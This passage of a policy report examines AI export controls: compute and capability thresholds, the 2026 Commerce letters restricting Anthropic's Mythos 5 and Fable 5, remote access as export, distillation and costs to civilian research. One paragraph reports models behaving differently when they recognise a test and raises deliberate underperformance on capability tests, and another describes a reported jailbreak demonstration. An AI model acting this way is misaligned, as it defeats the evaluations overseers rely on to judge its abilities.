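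American intelligence agencies' definition of a frontier model shows how broad such a trigger would be. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* quotes the definition, which covers any general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments of "reasoning, science, and overall capabilities". This is a sensible way to decide which models deserve attention, and it stays current as models improve. But using it to refuse access would restrict models for being useful.

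The ability to find hidden missile launchers would be easier to test because a government could hide some of its own during an exercise and know where they are. It could then give the model realistic satellite images and other data, and measure how far the model narrows the search.

### Errors near the line

Suppose a rule restricts any model that answers at least 80 of 100 test questions correctly. A model whose true success rate is 76% would reach that threshold by luck about one time in five, assuming the questions are independent. With 1,000 questions and the same 80% threshold, it would almost never do so. Testers could write 1,000 chemistry questions with enough work, but they might wait years to learn the answers to 1,000 serious questions about foreign governments.

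Real measurements can be much less precise. The American testing organisation METR estimates the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a law had set the threshold at 24 hours, regulators could not have told from that result whether it covered the model.

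The interval was so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to mark the limit of its ability. The problem recurred with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the model could work for "at least" 16 hours and was near the top of what METR's tasks could measure. It is getting hard to prove that a strong model lacks an ability, as the title of *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests. A test can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time.

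Broader indexes reduce the noise by combining many tests. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.7 on its capabilities index, with a 90% confidence interval from 140.9 to 143.7. The index's frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval spans about two and a half months of progress. That much error matters little in a historical chart, but it is large for a restriction meant to protect a six-month lead. The index is also a poor measure of any particular skill.

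As with the war games, a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. The study measured conduct rather than ability, but a capability threshold has the same weakness if a model does less than its best during the test.

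### Unreleased models

Public scores describe the models developers have chosen to release. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's charts, identifies three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that had not been released by early December. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration in AI progress is clear only when such internal models are included.

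A trigger that depends on release can miss the strongest models for months. During that time, a developer may use them for its own research, a spy may try to steal their weights, and a government may arrange private access for its analysts. A compute threshold can require notice when training begins, whether or not the developer ever releases the model. A capability rule can also cover internal models, but only if developers have to submit them for testing. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes regular independent assessments of developers above certain capability thresholds, including their "highly capable internal deployments".

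The model can also change after the test. More reinforcement learning, a better search tool or a team of agents working in parallel may raise its performance without new pretraining. A rule needs to specify which changes require another test, or the results will soon be out of date.

### Combining the triggers

A government can combine compute and capability thresholds in several ways, and small differences in wording change which models are restricted. The table assumes a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a reliable capability test.

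| Trigger for restriction | Restricts a weak model trained above 10^26? | Restricts a strong model trained below 10^26? | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Yes | No | Before training |
| Capability alone | No | Yes | After testing |
| Either one | Yes | Yes | Before training for large models, after testing for others |
| Both together | No | No | After testing |
| Compute for notice, then capability for restriction | No | No, unless another rule sends it for testing | Notice before training, restriction after testing |

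There is a good case for using training compute to decide when a developer must give notice, and tested capability to decide when to restrict a model. Training compute is a crude measure, but an unnecessary notice places little burden on a developer. A restriction burdens users much more, so it should depend on evidence about what the model can do.

As the last row of the table shows, requiring a model to cross the compute threshold before anyone tests it leaves the same gap as a rule that requires both compute and capability, and most of the Claude models of 2026 would have gone untested. The notice stage therefore needs a trigger besides compute. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests. A regulator could require notice of any model that comes close to the best on public tests, and of any large training run by a company that already has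 a frontier model. The EU can similarly add models below 10^25, but only if the Commission notices them.

OpenAI's proposal is stronger on testing but weaker on restriction. It would eventually require the most capable models to undergo CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The deadline would protect users from indefinite delays. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability from a rival would still need a separate legal power.

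The rule should also account for testing error. A model that answered 84 of 100 questions correctly would have a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%. With a threshold of 80%, that result would justify more testing but not a restriction. Officials could require the lower end of the interval to clear the threshold before they restrict a model, except where even a short delay could do great harm.

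Any compute threshold needs frequent revision. At sixfold annual progress, it goes out of date by a factor of six between annual reviews and by a factor of about 1.6 between quarterly ones. Officials should review it ahead of schedule if developers' reported totals begin to cluster just below it.

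## Licensing foreign access to models

A government that restricts a model must also decide which foreigners may still use it. Under a licensing system, officials decide whether a developer may supply a particular user. The United States has such a rule for military intelligence services, section 744.22 of its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited that section when it barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, a far larger group than the rule describes.

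### The military-intelligence rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in January 2021. The section, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, applies to "any item subject to the EAR", which includes many American goods, software and technologies that an ordinary foreign buyer can get without a licence. It would therefore cover the weights of a closed model, even though the control list no longer has an entry for them.

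Paragraph (a) requires a licence when an exporter knows that an item is meant, "entirely or in part", for the military intelligence of certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and countries that the United States embargoes or lists as supporters of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea. The requirement also covers their military intelligence offices abroad, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a Russian office in Vienna as well as the headquarters in Moscow.

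In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. A developer that ignored an account registered to a military unit could not claim it lacked knowledge. If nothing about a customer suggested a link to intelligence, paragraph (a) would not require a licence.

Paragraph (b) closes part of that gap by letting BIS tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence. A private notice of this kind is called an "is-informed" letter. Paragraph (c) allows only a narrow exception for the US government's own shipments. Under paragraph (e), BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

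Paragraph (f) defines a military-intelligence end user as any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. It lists China's Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, Russia's GRU and North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau, among others. The list only gives examples from the covered countries, so an unlisted naval reconnaissance unit in one of them also counts.

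The definition of end use is much narrower. It covers developing, producing, operating, installing or repairing items on American lists of military equipment, or incorporating something into them, to support a military-intelligence organisation. A model that helped to run the sensors on a reconnaissance drone might qualify. An analyst who uses a model to translate port notices and draft a warning about a blockade is not operating or repairing military equipment. The rule therefore applies to strategic analysis mainly because of who the user is. An exporter would still need a licence if China's Joint Staff bureau wanted a model only to translate newspapers.

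Section 744.22 does not cover civilian services such as China's Ministry of State Security, even when they study military questions. The neighbouring section covers them, but for China it applies only to a fixed list of items, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*.

### The proposal to add civilian services

In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) proposed dropping the word "military" so that the definition would cover any government intelligence organisation and anyone performing its functions on its behalf. The listed functions include planning, processing, analysis and dissemination, which closely match the intelligence cycle. BIS also wanted the definition to cover economic espionage. The rule would have covered a contractor that summarised foreign company records for a civilian spy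 agency.

The proposal would have abolished the separate category of military-intelligence end use, which BIS considered unnecessary under the wider definition of users. It would also have extended the rule to 45 countries, including Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would have presumed denial for China and seven other destinations, applied a stricter policy of denial to Russia and Belarus, and considered most of the rest case by case.

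This design suits analysis better than the existing rule because it depends on whom the work serves and doesn't require a connection to a weapon. It is also harder for sellers to comply with. A developer can look up the GRU's name, but it may have no way to discover that a data company in Amman processes documents for an intelligence service.

BIS took comments until 27 September 2024 and does not appear to have adopted the proposal. The proposal would have moved the intelligence rule to section 744.24, but in June 2026 the Commerce Secretary still cited section 744.22 and its old military-intelligence wording.

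### The letters of June 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the company intended Mythos for governments and selected partners, while Fable was widely available with filters that were supposed to block its most dangerous cyber abilities.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick demanding that it obtain an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The demand also covered deemed exports, meaning transfers of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, which the law treats as exports to their home countries. It therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

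Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not sort its users by nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to an article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown. One was section 744.22(b), the power to give individual notice of a military-intelligence risk. The other was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS had sent is-informed letters before, including to Nvidia about sales to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this letter was new. Earlier letters typically dealt with particular customers.

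On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use the model. Anthropic said the approved organisations operated and defended critical infrastructure in the United States. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

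He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that foreign access, including deemed exports, no longer required a licence. Anthropic restored general access on 1 July.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter warned of exploitation by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be right, because the letter could name the risk that section 744.22 requires without giving evidence of it.

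Officials gave a fuller explanation outside the letter. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government imposed the control only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

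Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. As Anthropic understood it, the tester asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic also argued that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases.

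The public record does not show who was right about the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI did such assessments. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, which he said was unnecessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments can review an ordinary licence application to BIS, so a worldwide restriction on two models received less scrutiny from other departments than a single export can.

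The dispute was over the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, and none of these public arguments concerned strategic analysis. The intelligence rule gave the government legal power to respond quickly. The case shows that a government can stop foreign access to a hosted model within hours, but it does not show whether doing so would make a rival's assessments worse.

### Whether remote access is an export

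A user in Toronto sent a prompt to Fable 5 on Anthropic's computers and got an answer back. Nobody using the model through Anthropic's service received its weights. If such an exchange does not export the model, section 744.22 does not let BIS require a licence for it, however dangerous the model may be.

BIS's record favours the view that foreign access to a model is not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if the user received no technology or source code. A deemed export requires the developer to have "released" technology to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that the mere possibility of access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

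The government could plausibly reply that the answers themselves might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyber attacks. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. This argument would cover working attack code much more easily than an essay on a rival's defence budget. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

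The other reply is that users can copy a model through distillation, so giving them access amounts to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and it is translated into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code and excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why it should make a chatbot's answers one.

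The letter relied on section 744.22, which lets BIS give notice of a risk involving military intelligence in listed countries. Yet the letter required a licence for every foreign national, including a Canadian in Canada. The government could argue that someone in an unlisted country might pass access on to a listed one. But that general possibility would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything, which would make the country list pointless.

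The government's position is much stronger for model weights. Sending a closed model's weights to a foreign computer transfers the technology itself, and giving a foreign engineer in California direct access to them may be a deemed export. But a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect developers' foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

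Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June after developers on its Canadian team lost access to Fable 5. It asked the court to set the directive aside, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the controls. The court therefore did not decide whether the directive was legal.

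Congress could answer the question directly by enacting the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026), but it still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. In late November, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) still described it as having passed only the House.

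The annual defence bill may carry some related measures. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills, but not the Remote Access Security Act. A November draft of one of the three, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. That would address rented computing but would not settle whether a prompt to an American model is an export.

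### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but exempts use through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

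The Chinese draft therefore draws the line almost where the critics of Lutnick's letter would. A Chinese developer could need a licence to install a restricted closed model in a data centre in Dubai, because the model would leave the developer's control, but it could keep serving customers in Dubai from computers in China without one.

The draft protects Beijing's technology more than it limits foreign intelligence analysis. A foreign ministry could use the hosted model to analyze newspapers, but sending secret files to a server in China would be reckless. It could analyze those files with an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines instead. The draft also lets Beijing keep its best future models closed. If it did, foreign agencies that have relied on Chinese open weights would have to find other models.

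### Three applicants under the American rule

Suppose three users want the same closed American model: China's Joint Staff Intelligence Bureau, a Chinese university laboratory that studies shipping and is partly funded by the armed forces, and an analyst at a Chinese freight company who wants to predict port delays. The table assumes, for comparison, that hosted access counts as an export.

| Applicant | Section 744.22 | 2024 proposal | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
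|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Staff Intelligence Bureau | Licence required, presumption of denial | Same | Licence required |
| University laboratory | Licence required if the developer knows the model is partly for military intelligence, or after notice from BIS | Also required if the laboratory performs intelligence functions for a civilian agency | Licence required |
| Freight company's analyst | No licence without a known intelligence link or notice from BIS | Same, with civilian intelligence links included | Licence required |

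The intelligence bureau is legally the easy case. Even if hosted access is not an export, a separate rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted in 2021 restricts American persons and companies from supporting such organisations. BIS can apply such rules to help that involves no controlled item, so running a model for the intelligence bureau would probably count as support. The practical difficulty is that the intelligence bureau is unlikely to apply under its own name.

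The laboratory is harder to judge. Military funding does not make a university an intelligence organisation. If the laboratory has a contract to deliver a model to the Joint Staff, a developer that knows of the contract would need a licence. If the laboratory keeps the model and delivers only a report, the text is less clear, because the intelligence service receives the analysis but not the exported model. Officials could resolve this with an is-informed letter about that laboratory, without affecting the rest of the university.

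The Chinese military's adaptation of Llama shows another limit of licensing. Meta had already published the weights, and the export regulations generally exclude published software and technology, so downloading the weights would not have required a licence even if the regulations had defined intelligence users perfectly.

The freight analyst might produce the same timeline of ship movements as the laboratory. Section 744.22 does not restrict this analyst's access because the timeline's reader is a shipping manager, not an intelligence officer. Under the June letter, Anthropic would have needed a licence for this analyst and for an equally harmless one in Brazil. But if the freight company also sells its timelines to a military intelligence service, paragraph (a) applies only if the developer knows about that second customer.

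### Front companies and resale

Experience with chip export rules suggests that a list of forbidden customers would be updated too slowly to control access to models, because a buyer can register a new company and open a model account much faster than the government adds names. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Commerce investigated it for months and handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. According to S&P Global, by July 2026 BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

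Resale also hides the user from the developer. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that foreign users may reach a model through an internal tool, an automated agent or a product that forwards their requests. For example, a translation company in Malaysia might build its service on an American model and sell it to hundreds of customers, including a consultancy that works for a military intelligence service. The developer would see only the translation company. Both the developer and the translation company could truthfully describe their direct customers as commercial.

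A developer could screen accounts for signs of intelligence use, but most alarms would be false because intelligence users are rare. Suppose a service has 50 million foreign accounts, 500 of which belong to people working for restricted intelligence agencies. A screen that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would find 450 intelligence users and flag about 50,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to an intelligence user. Someone would have to investigate the flagged accounts before cutting any off, and civilian researchers who study related subjects, such as a historian of naval blockades, would look especially suspicious.

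Signs that the licensing system is failing would include new resellers that grow quickly just after a ban, accounts that share payment details under different company names, and customers who refuse to identify their own users. A lack of applications from restricted agencies is weak evidence that the system is working, because they may be using a front company or an open-weight model.

### Distillation

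Distillation lets a restricted user obtain some of a model's abilities without its weights. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and stores the answers. It then adjusts the weights of its own model, the student, to make it give similar answers to the same prompts. If the stored answers contain worked reasoning, the student can learn methods as well as facts, though it may also copy the teacher's mistakes.

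This needs far less computing than training a frontier model from the beginning. If one developer had all of the nearly 200 million exchanges that Anthropic linked to suspected distillation, and each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, it would have about 200 billion tokens of training text. Using the earlier formula, training a student with 50 billion active parameters on that text once would take:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^11) = 6 × 10^22 operations

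That is less than a thousandth of 10^26. At the sustained speed used earlier, 750 H100 chips, the threshold in the rule on rented computing, could finish it in about three days. The student still has to start from a capable model, which takes much more computing to make. But once a developer has one, neither a compute threshold nor a limit on rented chips would do much to stop this step.

Distillation leaves more evidence than analysis does, because a distiller needs millions of answers covering many subjects. A developer can limit the number of requests per customer, look for coordinated accounts and hide the model's full reasoning. These defences hinder copying but do little to stop a patient analyst. They also inconvenience honest users, since a researcher may need the hidden reasoning to check an answer.

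Licensing might slow distillation by removing large accounts held by known rivals, but those rivals can spread their prompts across front companies. If a developer then releases the distilled model's weights, anyone can use the copied abilities, including intelligence services that never had access to the original. For a government trying to preserve a lead, monitoring for bulk extraction is therefore more useful than checking every foreign customer's nationality.

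### Proposed reforms

Six days after the June letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the tests behind it and the criteria for lifting the controls. They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). That question matters because restricting one company's model does little if rivals can use an equally capable one from another company.

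Published criteria would let developers check their models against the licensing rules. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the US export control list for technologies that officials have not yet classified elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security used it in January 2020 for certain software that automates the analysis of satellite images, requiring a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. The notice described the software's functions, so any developer could check whether its product matched. A similar notice could describe the dangerous ability in a frontier model.

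Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. The strongest support for his position is how long rules take. BIS proposed its expanded intelligence controls in July 2024 and was still using the old ones almost two years later, whereas a letter can stop a serious danger the same day. That speed is a good reason to keep an emergency power, but it does not explain why the restriction should continue for weeks without published reasons.

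A more targeted rule would also distinguish between model weights and hosted access. *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress*, a 2026 opinion article in The Blaze, argues for stricter licensing when a transaction permanently transfers a powerful capability, and for presumptive approval when a customer uses a monitored service. The distinction is sound because a developer can close an account but cannot retrieve a copied file. Closing an account is less effective against intelligence use, however, because a few hours of access may be enough to finish an assessment.

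BIS could cover that work by defining analysis of information for a listed country's intelligence service as a new end use, whether the service's own staff or a contractor does it. Unlike the present rule, this definition would not depend on munitions, so it would cover a laboratory that delivers only a report. Banks, universities and freight companies could still do the same analysis for other readers. Applying the definition would require someone to discover who receives the analysis, so it would work best against known contractors and provide a basis for prosecuting front companies later.

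Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the standards and process if the government wants the power to switch frontier models on and off. A statute could let BIS act immediately but make each letter expire after 30 days unless officials publish a reason, apply the same test to comparable models and obtain the interagency review that Lutnick's June letter lacked. That letter would have remained in force until BIS replaced or withdrew it. A deadline would make the government justify keeping a restriction, rather than leave the developer to negotiate its removal.

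## Protecting civilian research

A rule on foreign access to models can harm researchers who have nothing to do with intelligence. It can stop them publishing, take foreign students and staff off a project, or cut a laboratory off from the models it uses. It can also end independent study of the models themselves, which governments need too. Payne's nuclear war games and Allen and Peterson's test of slanted prompts both came from outside the AI companies and used closed models. Payne teaches in London, so under an order like the one of June 2026, a developer would need a licence to let him repeat the games on its newest model.

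American export law protects publication well and foreign staff partly. It gives researchers almost no protection against losing a commercial model.

### From the 1985 directive to the present rule

The main protection is the fundamental research exclusion, which keeps research intended for open publication outside export controls. It grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s. According to Physics Today, the government had used export controls and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreign nationals attended, and several scientific societies protested. In 1982, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson. The study concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open science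 had contributed little to the transfer.

President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defined fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and product development. The results were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency could control them only by classifying them, and had to consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. A university could then turn down secret work, or accept it knowing the conditions.

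The directive has gaps. It allows restrictions provided for in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and export controls are based on statutes. It also lets agencies review ongoing projects for possible classification, which Physics Today called a loophole. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as still current, though under pressure from newer research security rules.

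The export regulations turn this policy into a legal test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the regulations do not cover such technology or software if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

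A laboratory can lose the exclusion by accepting certain contract terms. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. If the sponsor can block publication for other reasons, the results do not qualify until that restriction ends. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, warns its staff that accepting limits on the citizenship of team members also forfeits the exclusion.

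A developer might ask outside testers of a closed model to keep a serious flaw secret for 90 days while it fixes the flaw. During that time, sharing controlled technical details with a foreign colleague could require a licence. The finding would regain its protection when the 90 days ended, so testers should insist on a fixed end date.

A neighbouring section, *Published* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers information that is already public. The regulations generally stop applying to technology and software once anyone can obtain and share them without restriction, and posting them on a public website is enough. The section also protects manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that researchers send to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers intending to make them public. Open weights under a permissive licence count as published, while weights whose licence forbids copying might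 not. The exceptions are narrow, covering some encryption software and files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun. They show that a government can restrict one dangerous kind of publication without ending the general protection.

### Where deemed exports begin

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not controlled technology given to researchers to do the work. Sharing such technology with a foreign member of the team inside the United States can be a deemed export. Whether the transfer needs a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. Mayer Brown notes that such a transfer can happen through training or collaboration, even if no one sends a file.

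Suppose a professor in Ohio and a doctoral student from China build a program that forecasts port congestion. They can publish the forecasts and the method, and the student can see both throughout the project. If a chip company lends them the confidential design of a controlled processor to make the program faster, the university may need a licence before showing the design to the student, even though the finished paper is exempt. If the professor later decides to sell the program instead of publishing it, the program becomes subject to the export regulations.

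A commercial model is also an input to the research. Before June 2026, the student could normally use one because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not treated remote use of software as an export. That access did not depend on the fundamental research exclusion, so the exclusion did not protect the student when the Commerce Department changed its position.

### What the June 2026 order meant inside the United States

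Under the order of 12 June, a French researcher lost access to Fable 5 whether they worked in Boston or in Paris. American researchers lost it too, and the shutdown lasted 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage, but a laboratory halfway through an experiment could not switch models without making its earlier and later results hard to compare.

If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, much of the compliance work would have fallen to universities and employers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control every system that sends prompts to a restricted model. For example, a biology laboratory might have 12 members, five of them foreign, and a shared program that sends instrument readings to Fable 5. The laboratory would have to find out who had started each job, remove the model from the program, or bar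 the five foreign members from using the program. If it accepted a citizenship limit to keep the model, its results might also lose the fundamental research exclusion.

The letter of 26 June took a better approach but covered very few people. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, it exempted approved organisations and their foreign employees, so those organisations did not have to divide teams by nationality. Ordinary university laboratories were not on the list and had to wait until the government lifted the controls.

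A developer's own precautions can also exclude researchers. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It said this policy had real drawbacks for its dealings with customers. A hospital whose ethics approval forbids outside storage could not use the model on patient records, regardless of its staff's nationality.

Governments can also restrict research through funding. In August 2026, the US Department of War gave 30 leading universities two weeks to review their links with foreign institutions on its Section 1286 list of security concerns (Times Higher Education, *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, 2026). Universities that kept those links could lose funding. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the last two annual defence acts reinforced limits on funding research with listed institutions. The fundamental research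 exclusion frees researchers from export licences but does not protect their funding.

### What earlier restrictions cost

The June shutdown was too short to show up in publication records, so the best evidence comes from earlier American measures against China. In 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage. The same year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had not reported foreign support. By July 2021, the cases NIH had disclosed involved 214 scientists.

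Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, estimated the effect on a much larger group. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. The first group was 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and the second was 78,086 who had published only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's output of biomedical papers fell by 2.1%, and citations of those papers by 10.1%, relative to the second group. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic. In interviews, 12 scientists described lost funding, fewer students and collaborators from China, and reluctance to start joint projects.

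A second comparison, *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), covers science and engineering more widely. It matched 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with colleagues from other countries. The scientists with Chinese ties later received 17.5% less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Those who moved to new topics generally lost less funding, but moving did not protect scientists of Asian descent, younger scientists or those in the most sensitive fields.

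The restrictions may not have caused all of this. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), a study of CVs and publications, found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive. Many of these changes began around 2016, before the China Initiative, and they extended to ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. The paper concludes that perceived hostility had a chilling effect, meaning that people changed their behaviour without any rule requiring it. This makes it harder to blame any single policy. It also means a narrow rule can do wide harm if officials announce it in a way that casts suspicion on a whole nationality.

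Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire*. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought of leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wished to avoid applying. The respondents were volunteers, and Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably exaggerate the initiative's effect. Of the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, which points to an inexpensive remedy.

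The restrictions also harmed Chinese research. In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans. Citations of the first group's work fell by 6%, and its papers in top journals by about 9%. By a rough calculation, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000, though the national total kept rising. Flynn and colleagues found little or no decline among researchers in China who had relied on American work. The two results are compatible, because losing a co-author does more harm than losing touch with American researchers whose papers are still available to read.

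These studies show that much of the harm from the restrictions fell on scientists who faced no accusations. According to *Pandora's Box*, the NIH's director acknowledged in 2024 that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian colleagues. The studies do not measure how many secrets the restrictions protected, so they cannot show whether the policy was worthwhile overall.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

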